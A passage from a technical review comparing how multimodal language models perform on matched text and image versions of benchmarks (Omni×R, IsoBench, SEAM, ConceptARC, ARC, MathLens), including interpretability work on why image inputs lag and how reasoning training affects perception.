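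The main results table in *Omni×R* overstates how much transcription helped the Gemini and Claude models, because it compares direct answers on the compact pictures with answers from transcripts of the clearer ones. In the table, Claude 3 Opus's score rises from 26.9% to 62.6%. It rises from 33.5% to 62.6% when both conditions use the clearer pictures, and from 26.9% to only 36.4% when both use the compact ones.

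The layout mattered partly because it affected how accurately the models read the text. Chen and colleagues measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, extra and missing characters divided by the length of the original text. For Claude 3 Opus, this rate fell from 0.19 to 0.05 when each option had its own line. GPT-4o's error rate was 0.11 in both layouts, and its transcript score barely changed, but its direct score rose from 60.1% to 65.5%. Perhaps GPT-4o read the compact pictures less accurately when it also had to solve the problem.

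Chen and colleagues counted the cursory responses to images that Fu and colleagues had noticed. They treated a response as having no reasoning if it opened with the answer and had fewer than 40 words. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave some reasoning for 89.1% of the text questions but only 54.3% of the image questions, which probably explains part of its loss after reading. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, went from 98.6% to 72.8%. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet gave some reasoning every time in both formats and still had the largest gaps in the table. But the rule doesn't distinguish short chains of reasoning from long ones, so they may have reasoned less about the images.

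Chen and colleagues also collected 100 problems from YouTube teaching videos, using video frames as the images and human transcriptions as the text. The gap was 6 points for GPT-4o, 8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 37 for Claude 3 Opus. Transcribing the frames first raised Claude 3 Opus from 41% to 63% but left GPT-4o at 79% and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 65%. Each problem is worth a full point, so the smaller gaps are imprecise. Still, Flash's result suggests that the large benefit of transcription on the drawn questions doesn't always carry over to real frames, which are more cluttered.

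### IsoBench on small models from 2025

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran IsoBench on four open models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters that accept text, images and sound. The table shows their scores alongside the 2024 result for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Text and image together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 67.1 | 58.6 | 8.5 | 61.5 |
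| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.1 | 57.6 | 10.5 | 66.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 63.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 66.2 | 60.3 | 5.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 68.9 | 50.2 | 18.7 | – |

The small models came close to GPT-4 Turbo's text score and beat its image score, leaving an average gap of 7.5 points between text and images. Open models had improved even more since LLaVA-1.5, which had scored below chance on the images.

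The comparison is rougher than the table suggests, because Wang and colleagues don't explain how they averaged the tasks and text formats. If they left out the chess puzzles, which hardly any model could solve in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's comparable image score would be about 57 and the rise in image scores would almost disappear. The narrowing of the gap is more certain, because GPT-4 Turbo's gap is at least 14 points whether one averages the text formats, weights every question equally or drops the puzzles. But IsoBench had been public since 2024, so the newer models may have been trained on it. The rerun also seems to have encouraged step-by-step reasoning, whereas some of the original prompts asked for the answer first.

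Adding the image to the text lowered the scores of three of the four models, and the average across all four fell by 2.6 points. Adding the image had also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on one of IsoBench's graph tasks.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments used simpler problems. A fact such as "Bob is curious" appeared either as a sentence or as a small labelled diagram, and the model had to combine it with a typed rule ("Curious people are purple") to choose one of four conclusions. When given only the fact they needed, the four models averaged 96.4% accuracy with sentences and 81.0% with diagrams. Adding irrelevant facts in the same format lowered accuracy to 94.5% with sentences and 65.3% with diagrams. The gap grew from about 15 points to 29, although the reasoning required was the same.

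They conclude that the main barrier is combining perception with reasoning, not perception itself. Three of the models were nearly perfect at picking out which of four facts appeared in the input, and they did substantially better on the reasoning problems when they listed all the facts before solving. This is good evidence for simple labelled diagrams, but it doesn't extend easily to geometry or crowded networks, because the diagrams contained printed words and few visual relations to misread. The recognition test also required the model to find only one fact, and it left out Phi-4 Multimodal, which had the lowest score on the diagrams. The models could still see the input while solving the problems, so they may have looked at it again instead of relying on their lists.

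### SEAM across successive releases

Tang and colleagues tested 21 models, including successive releases from the same developers, on SEAM. The benchmark has 3,200 four-option questions, split equally among chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. They asked every model to think step by step. The last column of the table corrects for the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Chance-corrected gap |
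|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 48.2 | 15.3 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5 | 56.0 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 15.2 | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.8 | 54.5 | 26.3 | 47% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44.8 | 41.4 | 3.4 | 17% |
| InternVL3-78B | 52.5 | 42.7 | 9.8 | 36% |

The gap in points widened in all three families, mainly because text scores rose faster than image scores. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, the text score rose by 14.3 points while the image score fell by 1.5, which is little more than sampling error. InternVL3-78B scored 7.7 points higher than its predecessor on text and 1.3 higher on images. GPT-5's image score rose by 15.0 points, and it lost a smaller share of its above-chance text accuracy on images than GPT-4o did. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so longer reasoning may account for some of that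 gain.

GPT-5's true gap may be wider than the table shows. On graph theory, it scored 79.1% from text and 68.4% from drawings, but 99.9% when it had both. Its two smaller versions scored about 77% to 79% from text and at least 99% with both. The drawings probably don't explain such a large improvement, because the models read them far from perfectly. Something in the text-only set-up may have made the models fail most of one of the four graph tasks, which would lower their scores by about that much. If GPT-5 could score 99.9% on the graph questions from text, its overall gap would be about 22 points.

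The gap between text and image scores also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On chess, GPT-5 did slightly better from pictures of the board (74.6%) than from notation (71.0%). On music, it scored 80.6% from text notation and 34.3% from sheet music, hardly better than GPT-4o's 32.8%. None of the 21 models scored above 41% from sheet music. On graph questions, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 97.4% from text and 41.4% from drawings, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9% and 44.6%.

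Low resolution could be part of the reason models struggle with music. The pictures were 600 pixels square, and SEAM's settings allow pieces of 24 to 48 bars, so individual notes may have been very small. SEAM found that resolution had almost no effect, but it tested this only on chess boards, with two Qwen2.5-VL models. Chess pieces are large and easy to recognise, so that result is weak evidence about notes on a stave.

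GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of a question 62.7% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Most of that improvement follows from higher accuracy, since the agreement expected by chance is about 53% for GPT-5 and 37% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 is about 10 points above chance and GPT-4o about 13, so these results don't suggest that the newer model treats the two versions more alike.

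### What happens inside the models

Accuracy scores don't show where in the model the loss occurs. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three open models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, on text and image versions of five simple tasks. The models counted objects, did arithmetic, named the colour of an object from its position, recalled a fact about a person or landmark, and judged the mood of a scene. They did better on text in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions were Pixtral's counting (49.3% from text and 66.1% from images) and its colour naming (77.4% from text and 80.6% from images).

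Some pairs are more closely matched than others. The arithmetic task uses the same kind of sum in both versions, typed or drawn. The recall task gives a name in one version and a photograph in the other, so with the photograph the model must recognise the person or place before it can recall anything.

Gemma-3 had a larger average gap over the five tasks than Qwen2-VL (15.6 points compared with 12.6), even though its language model was trained on both images and text from the beginning, while Qwen2-VL's started as a text-only model. The models differ in other ways too, but early training on images clearly wasn't enough to remove the gap, which suggests that attaching vision late isn't the only cause.

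#### Finding and swapping circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for most of its performance on a task. Here, a component is an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a single neuron, each at one position in the input. To find the circuit for counting, the researchers pair prompts that have different answers, such as three and two. They want to know how much the gap between the model's scores for "three" and "two" would change if one component took the value it has on the other prompt. Testing every component separately would take too long, so they estimate all the effects at once from gradients.

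They rank the components by estimated effect and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance. The measure is called faithfulness:

F = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

Here L is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. L_full is L in the intact model, L_circuit is L when every component outside the circuit takes its value from the other prompt, and L_none is L when every component does. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and the image circuits 15%.

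Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into the parts that process the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question, and the last token, where the answer forms. They measured overlap as the number of components in both the text and image circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for the overlap of random circuits of the same size. Overlap between the text and image versions of a task averaged only 18%. It was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last token. The low overlap for the question is surprising because its wording is nearly the same in both versions.

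Different components can still perform the same function. To test this, the researchers replaced the question part of the text circuit with that of the image circuit, and vice versa. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the parts for the last token. When they swapped the data parts, it dropped to about the level of randomly chosen components. They therefore attribute the gap to the processing of the data tokens.

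The swaps show where the two versions differ, but not that this difference causes wrong answers. A model with no performance gap might also need different components to process image vectors and word vectors, because they are different kinds of input. Stronger evidence for the diagnosis comes from changing the image vectors and seeing whether accuracy improves.

#### Moving image vectors to earlier layers

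As visual tokens pass through the language model, their vectors become more similar to those of the matching text. Most of this happens in the later layers, after the question tokens have collected information from the image. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the more text-like vectors arrive too late to be useful. They ran each image through the model once, saved its vectors from later layers, and ran it again with those vectors inserted into earlier layers. This technique, called back-patching, requires no training. It raised image accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

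The gains were uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on judging moods, and without that result the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Accuracy on the recall task rose by at most 2.4 points. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy. Back-patching added between 3.2 and 4.6 points on 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard question set.

One third is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each model and task, reported the best, and don't describe confirming the choice on separate questions. To check whether extra computation alone could explain the gains, they also back-patched the text prompts. Text accuracy improved by less than image accuracy in roughly 79% of cases, but it was already above 97% in five of the 15 combinations of model and task, which left little room for improvement in those five. The experiment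 makes late processing a credible cause of part of the gap, but most of it remains unexplained.

#### A different account of the delay

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) agree that models use image information late but give a different reason. They argue that visual tokens reach the language model rich in meaning because the vision encoder has already processed them, while words arrive with little context and need many layers of processing. On this view, the model spends its early layers on the text and uses the image near the end.

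Most of their evidence comes from PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with 18 layers, and they repeated parts of the analysis on PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. In PaliGemma-3B, each visual token's vector stayed very similar from one layer to the next. The researchers also replaced the vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. This barely changed the model's output when they did it to the visual tokens (a divergence of 0.20), but changed it drastically when they did it to the text tokens (34.23).

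That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text tokens include the last position, from which the model produces its next word, so overwriting them with unfinished vectors is bound to disrupt the output. The small effect for visual tokens could mean that their vectors hardly change, as Shanbhag and colleagues believe, or that the rest of the model has already extracted the necessary information from the image by then, as Nikankin and colleagues' account implies. PaliGemma's attention to the image peaked at layer 16, which favours the first explanation, though attention alone doesn't show that the information affected the answer.

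The two papers conflict most directly over whether visual tokens need further processing. Back-patching helped, which would be hard to explain if the tokens arrived fully processed. Small changes between layers can also add up. The similarity of about 0.91 that Shanbhag and colleagues report between two of the later layers corresponds to a rotation of about 24 degrees in a single step.

They also replaced eight visual tokens per image with the most similar caption words, and the model attended more to those positions. They take this as a sign that words need more processing. A simpler possibility is that the model attends more to anything resembling text. When they removed the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. Question accuracy rose to 72% when they removed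 only five or ten heads.

Wang and colleagues' results complicate the idea that models ignore images until their final layers. In their tests with facts spread across text, images and sound, spreading attention more evenly in the first four layers improved accuracy, while doing so in later layers had little effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right. Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 images in most experiments and didn't compare accuracy on matched text and image questions, so their results don't show how much of the image-text gap comes from the delay.

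## Abstract puzzles as text and as images, from GPT-4V to o3

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gave the same family of grid puzzles, ConceptARC, to GPT-4V in 2023 and to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Both times, performance was far worse with images than with text. In the 2025 study, the models also had to state the rule behind each puzzle, which helps show where they went wrong. When given images, o3 often stated the right rule but then produced the wrong grid.

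### A puzzle as digits and as a picture

ConceptARC copies the format of ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), a benchmark of abstract reasoning that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or counting. The tasks are meant to be easy for people.

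In the text version, each colour is a digit from 0 to 9. In the invented pair below, a red shape (2) on a black background (0) moves one cell to the right.

```
Input      Output
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
2 2 0 0    0 2 2 0
0 2 0 0    0 0 2 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
```

The image version shows the same pair as grids of coloured squares. The two versions are formally equivalent, but the text version lists every cell separately, while a model given the image has to work out the number of rows and columns. Digits also have a numerical order, which colours lack.

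### GPT-4 and GPT-4V in 2023

Some people had argued that it was unfair to compare humans, who saw pictures, with a model that received only digits. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, therefore tested whether GPT-4V would do better with pictures. To save money, they gave it only 48 "minimal" tasks, three very simple ones for each concept. ConceptARC includes these tasks to check that human participants are paying attention. The table gives the percentage solved within three guesses.

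| Solver | Format | 48 minimal tasks | 480 regular tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Images | 95 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | Text | 69 | 33 |
| GPT-4V, with a solved example | Images | 23 | – |
| GPT-4V, without a solved example | Images | 25 | – |

GPT-4 also had a solved example, so the closest comparison is between its 69% and the 23% GPT-4V scored with one, a gap of 46 points. With only 48 tasks, the standard error of that gap is about 9 points, which is far too small for the gap to be noise. The solved example may have hurt GPT-4V, since some of its wrong answers included details from the example. GPT-4V was also inconsistent. It solved 11 tasks with the example and 12 without, but only seven tasks both times.

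The two scores come from separate releases of GPT-4, which may account for some of the gap. The answer formats also differed, with GPT-4 writing out the digits of the new grid and GPT-4V describing the grid in words and giving its dimensions. Mitchell and colleagues chose descriptions for GPT-4V because it couldn't consistently convert a picture of a grid into text, whether as digits or colour names. In early trials, they also tried putting several grids into one image, but GPT-4V solved puzzles only when each grid came as a separate image.

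### Reasoning models in 2025

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on all 480 regular tasks, both as text and as images. Each model had one attempt per task and had to return the grid as digits. The table shows the percentage of grids that were exactly right. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they write before answering.

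| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Text with Python | Image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 8.1 | 62.7 | 77.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | – | – |

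Humans, who saw images, got 73.0% right on their first attempt. That is below o3's score from text but far above every model's score from images.

GPT-4V's 25% in 2023 and o3's 5.6% in 2025 don't show that models got worse, because GPT-4V had much easier tasks and three guesses instead of one, and it could answer in words. The number of guesses alone makes a big difference. In the original ConceptARC study, humans scored 91% with three guesses and 73% with one.

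Guessing a whole grid correctly is almost impossible, so the relative gap needs no correction for chance. The four reasoning models lost between 89% and 94% of their text accuracy when given images. The last three models in the table, which are not reasoning models, have smaller gaps in points only because of the floor effect. With images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B almost never answered in the required format and Llama 4 Scout often did not, so their zeros may partly reflect formatting errors.

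More reasoning effort helped o3 with text but not with images. When effort went from low to medium, its text score rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, while its image score fell from 6.7% to 5.6%, a drop of about five tasks.

With Python available, the same increase in effort raised o3's image score from 18.1% to 29.2%. Beger and colleagues found that o3 spent most of the extra effort on running more code. A program can divide a picture into cells and calculate each cell's colour from the pixels, which turns the image into something close to the text version. The rise from 5.6% to 29.2% at medium effort therefore doesn't show that o3's own perception improved. Python did nothing for o3's text score, as one would expect if its main use was to read the picture. (o3 can normally crop and zoom into images as well, but the prompt for the tests without Python told it not to use any external tools.)

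Python helped Claude and Gemini much less, raising their scores on images by less than 2 points each. Even o3 scored 46 points lower on images than on text with Python in both conditions.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

The models had to state their rule in words along with the grid. Beger and colleagues read the rules and sorted them into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that didn't fit them.

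For example, one puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Claude produced this rule from the text version. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every demonstration.

The next table gives percentages for o3 at medium effort, calculated from Beger and colleagues' breakdown of the rules. The last column shows how often o3's grid was right on tasks where it stated the intended rule.

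| Format | Right grid | Intended rule | Any rule that fits | Right grid, given the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1 | 55 | 83 | 97 |
| Images | 5.6 | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Text with Python | 75.6 | 57 | 86 | 96 |
| Images with Python | 29.2 | 40 | 59 | 51 |

Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 146 tasks from images but produced the right grid for only 15 of them. From text, it stated the rule for 262 tasks and produced the right grid for 253 of them. The tasks it understood from images were probably among the easier ones, which makes the failures more striking. Grid accuracy alone would therefore greatly understate how much o3 understood from the images. With Python, Gemini also found the intended rule from images more often (23.5% of tasks) than it produced the right grid (5.8%), as did Claude (14.4% and 6.9%).

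Beger and colleagues report that the models often got the size of the grid wrong, and also placed objects slightly off and gave colours the wrong digits. In the tests with Python, the researchers judged that such visual errors affected 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Yet the output grids almost always followed the stated rule, in 97% of cases for o3. The models probably applied a sensible rule to a grid they had misread. For example, a model can correctly infer that the top object disappears but still give a wrong answer because it counts 12 rows instead of 11.

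However, these judgements come from reading the models' answers. A missing row could mean the model miscounted the rows in the picture, or counted correctly and lost its place while writing the digits.

Images also made it harder for o3 to find the rule. The difference between text and images is 24 points for intended rules and about 47 points for rules of any kind that fit the demonstrations. The second figure better measures how much images hurt rule-finding, because many of the rules o3 found from text relied on unintended patterns, including some in the digits themselves. By that measure, a large part of the 71.5-point gap was already there before o3 wrote the grid. Misread demonstrations may have caused much of this, but the study can't separate their effect from that of weaker reasoning about images.

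*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) also points to perception. On ARC-style puzzles, models did significantly better when they transcribed the images before solving than when they solved directly from the images, and most of the gain came from fewer perception errors.

### Does the answer format favour text?

A model that receives digits and must return digits can copy every cell that stays the same. If it receives a picture instead, it has to count the cells and convert each colour into a digit, even where nothing changes. This extra work could account for some of the measured gap. People in the human study didn't have to do it because they coloured in a grid with an editing tool.

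The image prompt may have added to the difficulty. It lists the ten colours in digit order but doesn't state which digit each one stands for, although its sample grid shows the digits for black, blue and yellow. So a model could recognise magenta and still write the wrong digit. Beger and colleagues count this as a visual error, so their error rates include some mistakes that aren't strictly perceptual.

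The prompt also said that the model could describe the grid in natural language using the colour numbers, then gave a grid of digits as an example. A few answers described the grid in words, and the researchers marked them wrong. When the researchers accepted digit grids with extra characters such as brackets and commas, Claude's text score rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while no model's image score changed. Strict marking of digit grids therefore made the gap between Claude's text and image scores look smaller.

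The answer format can't explain the whole gap. The rules are written in words in both conditions, yet o3 found far fewer of them from images. GPT-4V didn't have to write digits in 2023 either, and it still scored 46 points below GPT-4.

If copying were the main problem, the gap should be widest on tasks with large answers. In the "Clean Up" group, the model has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, while answers in the "Count" group are often a single row or column. With Python, o3 scored 46.7% from text and 23.3% from images on Clean Up, and 80.0% and 53.3% on Count. The gaps are about the same, at 23 and 27 points. Each group has only 30 tasks, so this is a weak test, but I see no sign in it that large answers widened the gap. A more direct test would have a model copy a pictured grid into digits without solving anything.

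Text may have a further advantage because models have seen so many of these puzzles as digits. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect that models have adapted to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles. Tokenizers may also handle rows of symbols less well. In either case, a model's score on the digit version is partly due to the convenient notation, and the gap between text and image performance would probably be smaller if the text used unfamiliar symbols.

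### Finding the rule from images and applying it to text

In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) split the solving of each of the 400 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set into two steps. A model first wrote down the rule from the demonstrations, shown as either text or images, and then applied that rule to produce the answer. To compare text with images in the first step, the researchers always presented the second step as text. To compare them in the second step, they always used the rule found from images.

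| Model | One step, text only | Rule from text, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Finding the rule from images instead of text raised accuracy by 3.0 to 3.5 points, but using images for the second step lowered it by 7 to 20.5 points. (The paper's running text puts Gemini's scores with text in the second step 2 points higher than its table does.) Zhang and colleagues argue that pictures make overall patterns easier to notice, since cells in the same column touch in a picture but may be dozens of tokens apart in text. Text makes it easier to pick out one cell, and the models sometimes confused neighbouring cells in pictures of large grids.

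The loss from applying rules to images is consistent with o3's results on ConceptARC. The benefit of finding rules from images is harder to reconcile with those results, because o3 found far fewer rules from images than from text. The design of the second step may explain the difference. The model saw all the demonstrations again as text, with a prompt to check the proposed rule and find a new one if it was wrong. A bad rule from the images therefore did little harm, while a good one could help the model solve a puzzle it would have failed from text alone. For Gemini and o4-mini, a rule found from text barely improved on the one-step score, perhaps because the model would have worked out the same rule anyway.

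These results are stronger evidence that images are useful as a second check than that models find rules more reliably from images. Each model also gained only 12 to 14 puzzles out of 400.

Zhang and colleagues also had models check their finished answers and correct them in up to three rounds. Checking with pictures of the grids raised o4-mini's accuracy from 42.25% to 44.75%, while checking with text raised it to 43.25%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8.25% to 12.0% with pictures and to 8.75% with text. Here too, pictures helped the models judge the overall pattern, but the models still wrote their answers from text.

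### Adding pictures to the digits

In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) used the same grid format for 200 puzzles based on everyday objects and physical events, such as melting ice, pulleys and pendulums. They tested newer models with digits alone and with digits and pictures together, but the prompts with pictures also encouraged the model to think of a real-world analogy. Any change could therefore come from the pictures or from the prompt, so the comparison is not a paired test of text against images.

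The models attempted each puzzle six times in each condition, three times with each of two prompts. The table gives the share of puzzles with at least one exactly right answer and the share of all responses that were exactly right.

| Model | Solved at least once, digits → with pictures | Right responses, digits → with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.3 → 37.3 | 15.9 → 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 8.0 |
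| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.4 → 11.0 | 4.5 → 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.2 → 5.7 | 2.0 → 1.4 |

Three of the models did slightly worse on both measures with pictures. GPT-5.2 gave more correct responses with pictures but solved about two fewer questions, so the extra correct responses were mostly repeat successes on questions it could already solve. When Chen and colleagues accepted grids with minor errors, GPT-5.2 did better with pictures on both measures.

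The effect varied widely by subject. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the electric clock puzzles from digits alone and all of them with pictures. Pictures raised GPT-5.2's score on pendulum puzzles from 0% to 75%. Both models did worse with pictures on some other subjects, though not the same ones. With 200 puzzles spread over 35 categories, these changes may rest on only a few puzzles.

Chen and colleagues also report that each model solved more puzzles in the two conditions combined than in either one alone, with GPT-5.2 reaching a combined 48.3%. They take the increase as a sign that pictures and digits help with different puzzles. They may be right, but the combined score counts twelve attempts instead of six, and more attempts would have raised it even without pictures. Comparing it with the score from twelve attempts with digits alone would show how much of the increase came from the pictures.

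## Whether longer verbal reasoning improves what models see

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, but without image tools they encode the picture only once, at the start. Longer reasoning could still improve perception if the model uses the visual tokens better or catches its own misreadings. It could also worsen perception if the model comes to rely on its own text instead of the image. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, mostly in open models with about 7 billion parameters.

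### How reasoning training is applied to images

Developers usually start with an existing multimodal model and train it in one or two stages. In the first stage, which some skip, the model learns to reproduce long written solutions to problems. The problems may include images (multimodal fine-tuning) or only text (text-only fine-tuning), in which case developers hope that good reasoning habits will carry over to images.

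Text-only solutions can be much longer than multimodal ones. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 820 tokens in the multimodal solutions used for Vision-R1, an open reasoning model, and about 8,200 in DeepMath, a text-only collection.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks the final result and the format of each, and training makes the better answers more likely. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, describe the usual algorithm, GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

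advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes five answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't distinguish a misread diagram from an arithmetic mistake. It also reinforces a misreading that happens to lead to the right result. But correct readings lead to correct answers more often, so this training can improve perception without testing it directly.

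### Geometry problems with separate tests of perception

Chung and colleagues built MathLens, a set of 926 geometry problems, to measure perception separately from reasoning. Each problem starts as a list of symbolic facts, such as "AB is perpendicular to BC". From that list, software produces a diagram, a full description in words, and about seven simple questions, called probes, each about one fact. For example, a model might have to choose which of two angles measures 50 degrees. The description contains everything in the diagram that the solution needs, which wasn't always true of the text in MathVerse.

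The table shows six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column is an unweighted average over the ten kinds of fact the probes cover. Guessing would score 50% on the probes.

| Model | Training so far | Text | Diagram | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None for reasoning | 38.9 | 33.2 | 63.6 |
| VL-Rethinker | Reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 35.7 | 67.2 |
| R1-ShareVL | Reinforcement learning | 42.1 | 35.4 | 71.0 |
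| R1-OneVision | Multimodal fine-tuning | 36.7 | 29.8 | 58.8 |
| R1-OneVision | + reinforcement learning | 35.9 | 32.0 | 64.2 |
| Vision-R1 | Multimodal fine-tuning | 35.2 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| Vision-R1 | + reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Revisual-R1 | Text-only fine-tuning | 62.3 | 39.2 | 70.4 |
| Revisual-R1 | + reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| OVR | Text-only fine-tuning | 66.2 | 38.7 | 73.3 |
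| OVR | + reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 43.7 | 76.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the probe average by 3 to 7 points in all six models. Fine-tuning on text alone raised it by about 7 points in Revisual-R1 and 10 in OVR. Multimodal fine-tuning lowered it by about 5 points in R1-OneVision and 2 in Vision-R1, and their accuracy on diagrams also fell. The cause may be weak training data rather than the images themselves, since Chung and colleagues consider the available multimodal solutions too short and easy.

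Most of the models became much better at recognising that points lie on the same circle, but recognition of equal lengths hardly improved, perhaps because a model has to compare small marks on lines that are far apart.

The image-text gap widened even as perception improved. Text-only fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 6 points on diagrams and by 23 to 27 on text, so the gap grew from 5.7 points to 23.1 in Revisual-R1 and 27.5 in OVR. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy more on diagrams than on text, especially in Revisual-R1, narrowing the gaps to 18.0 and 26.7 points respectively.

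#### Second looks, or better guesses?

Chung and colleagues suggest that text-only fine-tuning helps partly because it teaches models to go back and correct first impressions. They counted how often the two text-trained models wrote "Wait" or "But wait" in answers to the probes. These phrases were more common when only the trained model was right than when both it and the original model were right.

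This is suggestive, but harder questions may lead the model to reconsider more often, whether or not reconsidering helps. It would be better to compare the questions that the trained model corrected with those it still got wrong.

One example shows how reasoning can help with a perceptual question. A diagram has a 25-degree angle at point V, and the model must choose between angles YVW and ZVY. The original model chose ZVY. After text-only fine-tuning, Revisual-R1 compared both options and ruled out ZVY because the diagram has no line from V to Z. It used the answer options and the rules of geometry as well as the picture. Higher probe scores could therefore come from better reasoning about the same visual information rather than from extracting more of it.

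#### Familiar diagrams

Some gains depend on how the diagram is drawn. Vision-R1 scored 9.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the diagrams from the original source, but only 2.8 points higher on newly drawn diagrams of the same problems. The model may have learned the style of textbook figures, or seen some of these figures in training.

Chung and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer after they flipped, rotated or relabelled a diagram, or added lines to it. The original model's answers agreed 31.0% of the time. Agreement fell to 24.0% and 21.1% after multimodal fine-tuning. It rose to between 37% and 50% in the fully trained models, except for R1-OneVision, which reached 28.5%.

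#### Errors that remain

As perception and reasoning improved, a larger share of the remaining errors fell into a third category, in which the model answers the probes correctly and solves the text version but fails on the diagram. Chung and colleagues call these errors "multimodal-specific" and treat them as failures to combine two skills the model has. Their explanation resembles the "reasoning-access gap" that Lau and colleagues proposed for rendered text.

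Some of these errors may still be perceptual. A probe points the model to a single fact and offers two choices, while the full problem requires it to find every relevant fact unprompted. The model can also pass a probe by guessing.

Small error rates in reading single facts can also add up to a sizeable gap between text and diagram scores. OpenAI's o3 averaged 95.7% on the probes, yet it scored 74.5% from text and 61.4% from diagrams. If a problem has seven facts and the errors are independent, a model that reads each fact correctly 95.7% of the time reads all seven correctly in only about 74% of problems.

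### Hallucination and the length of an answer

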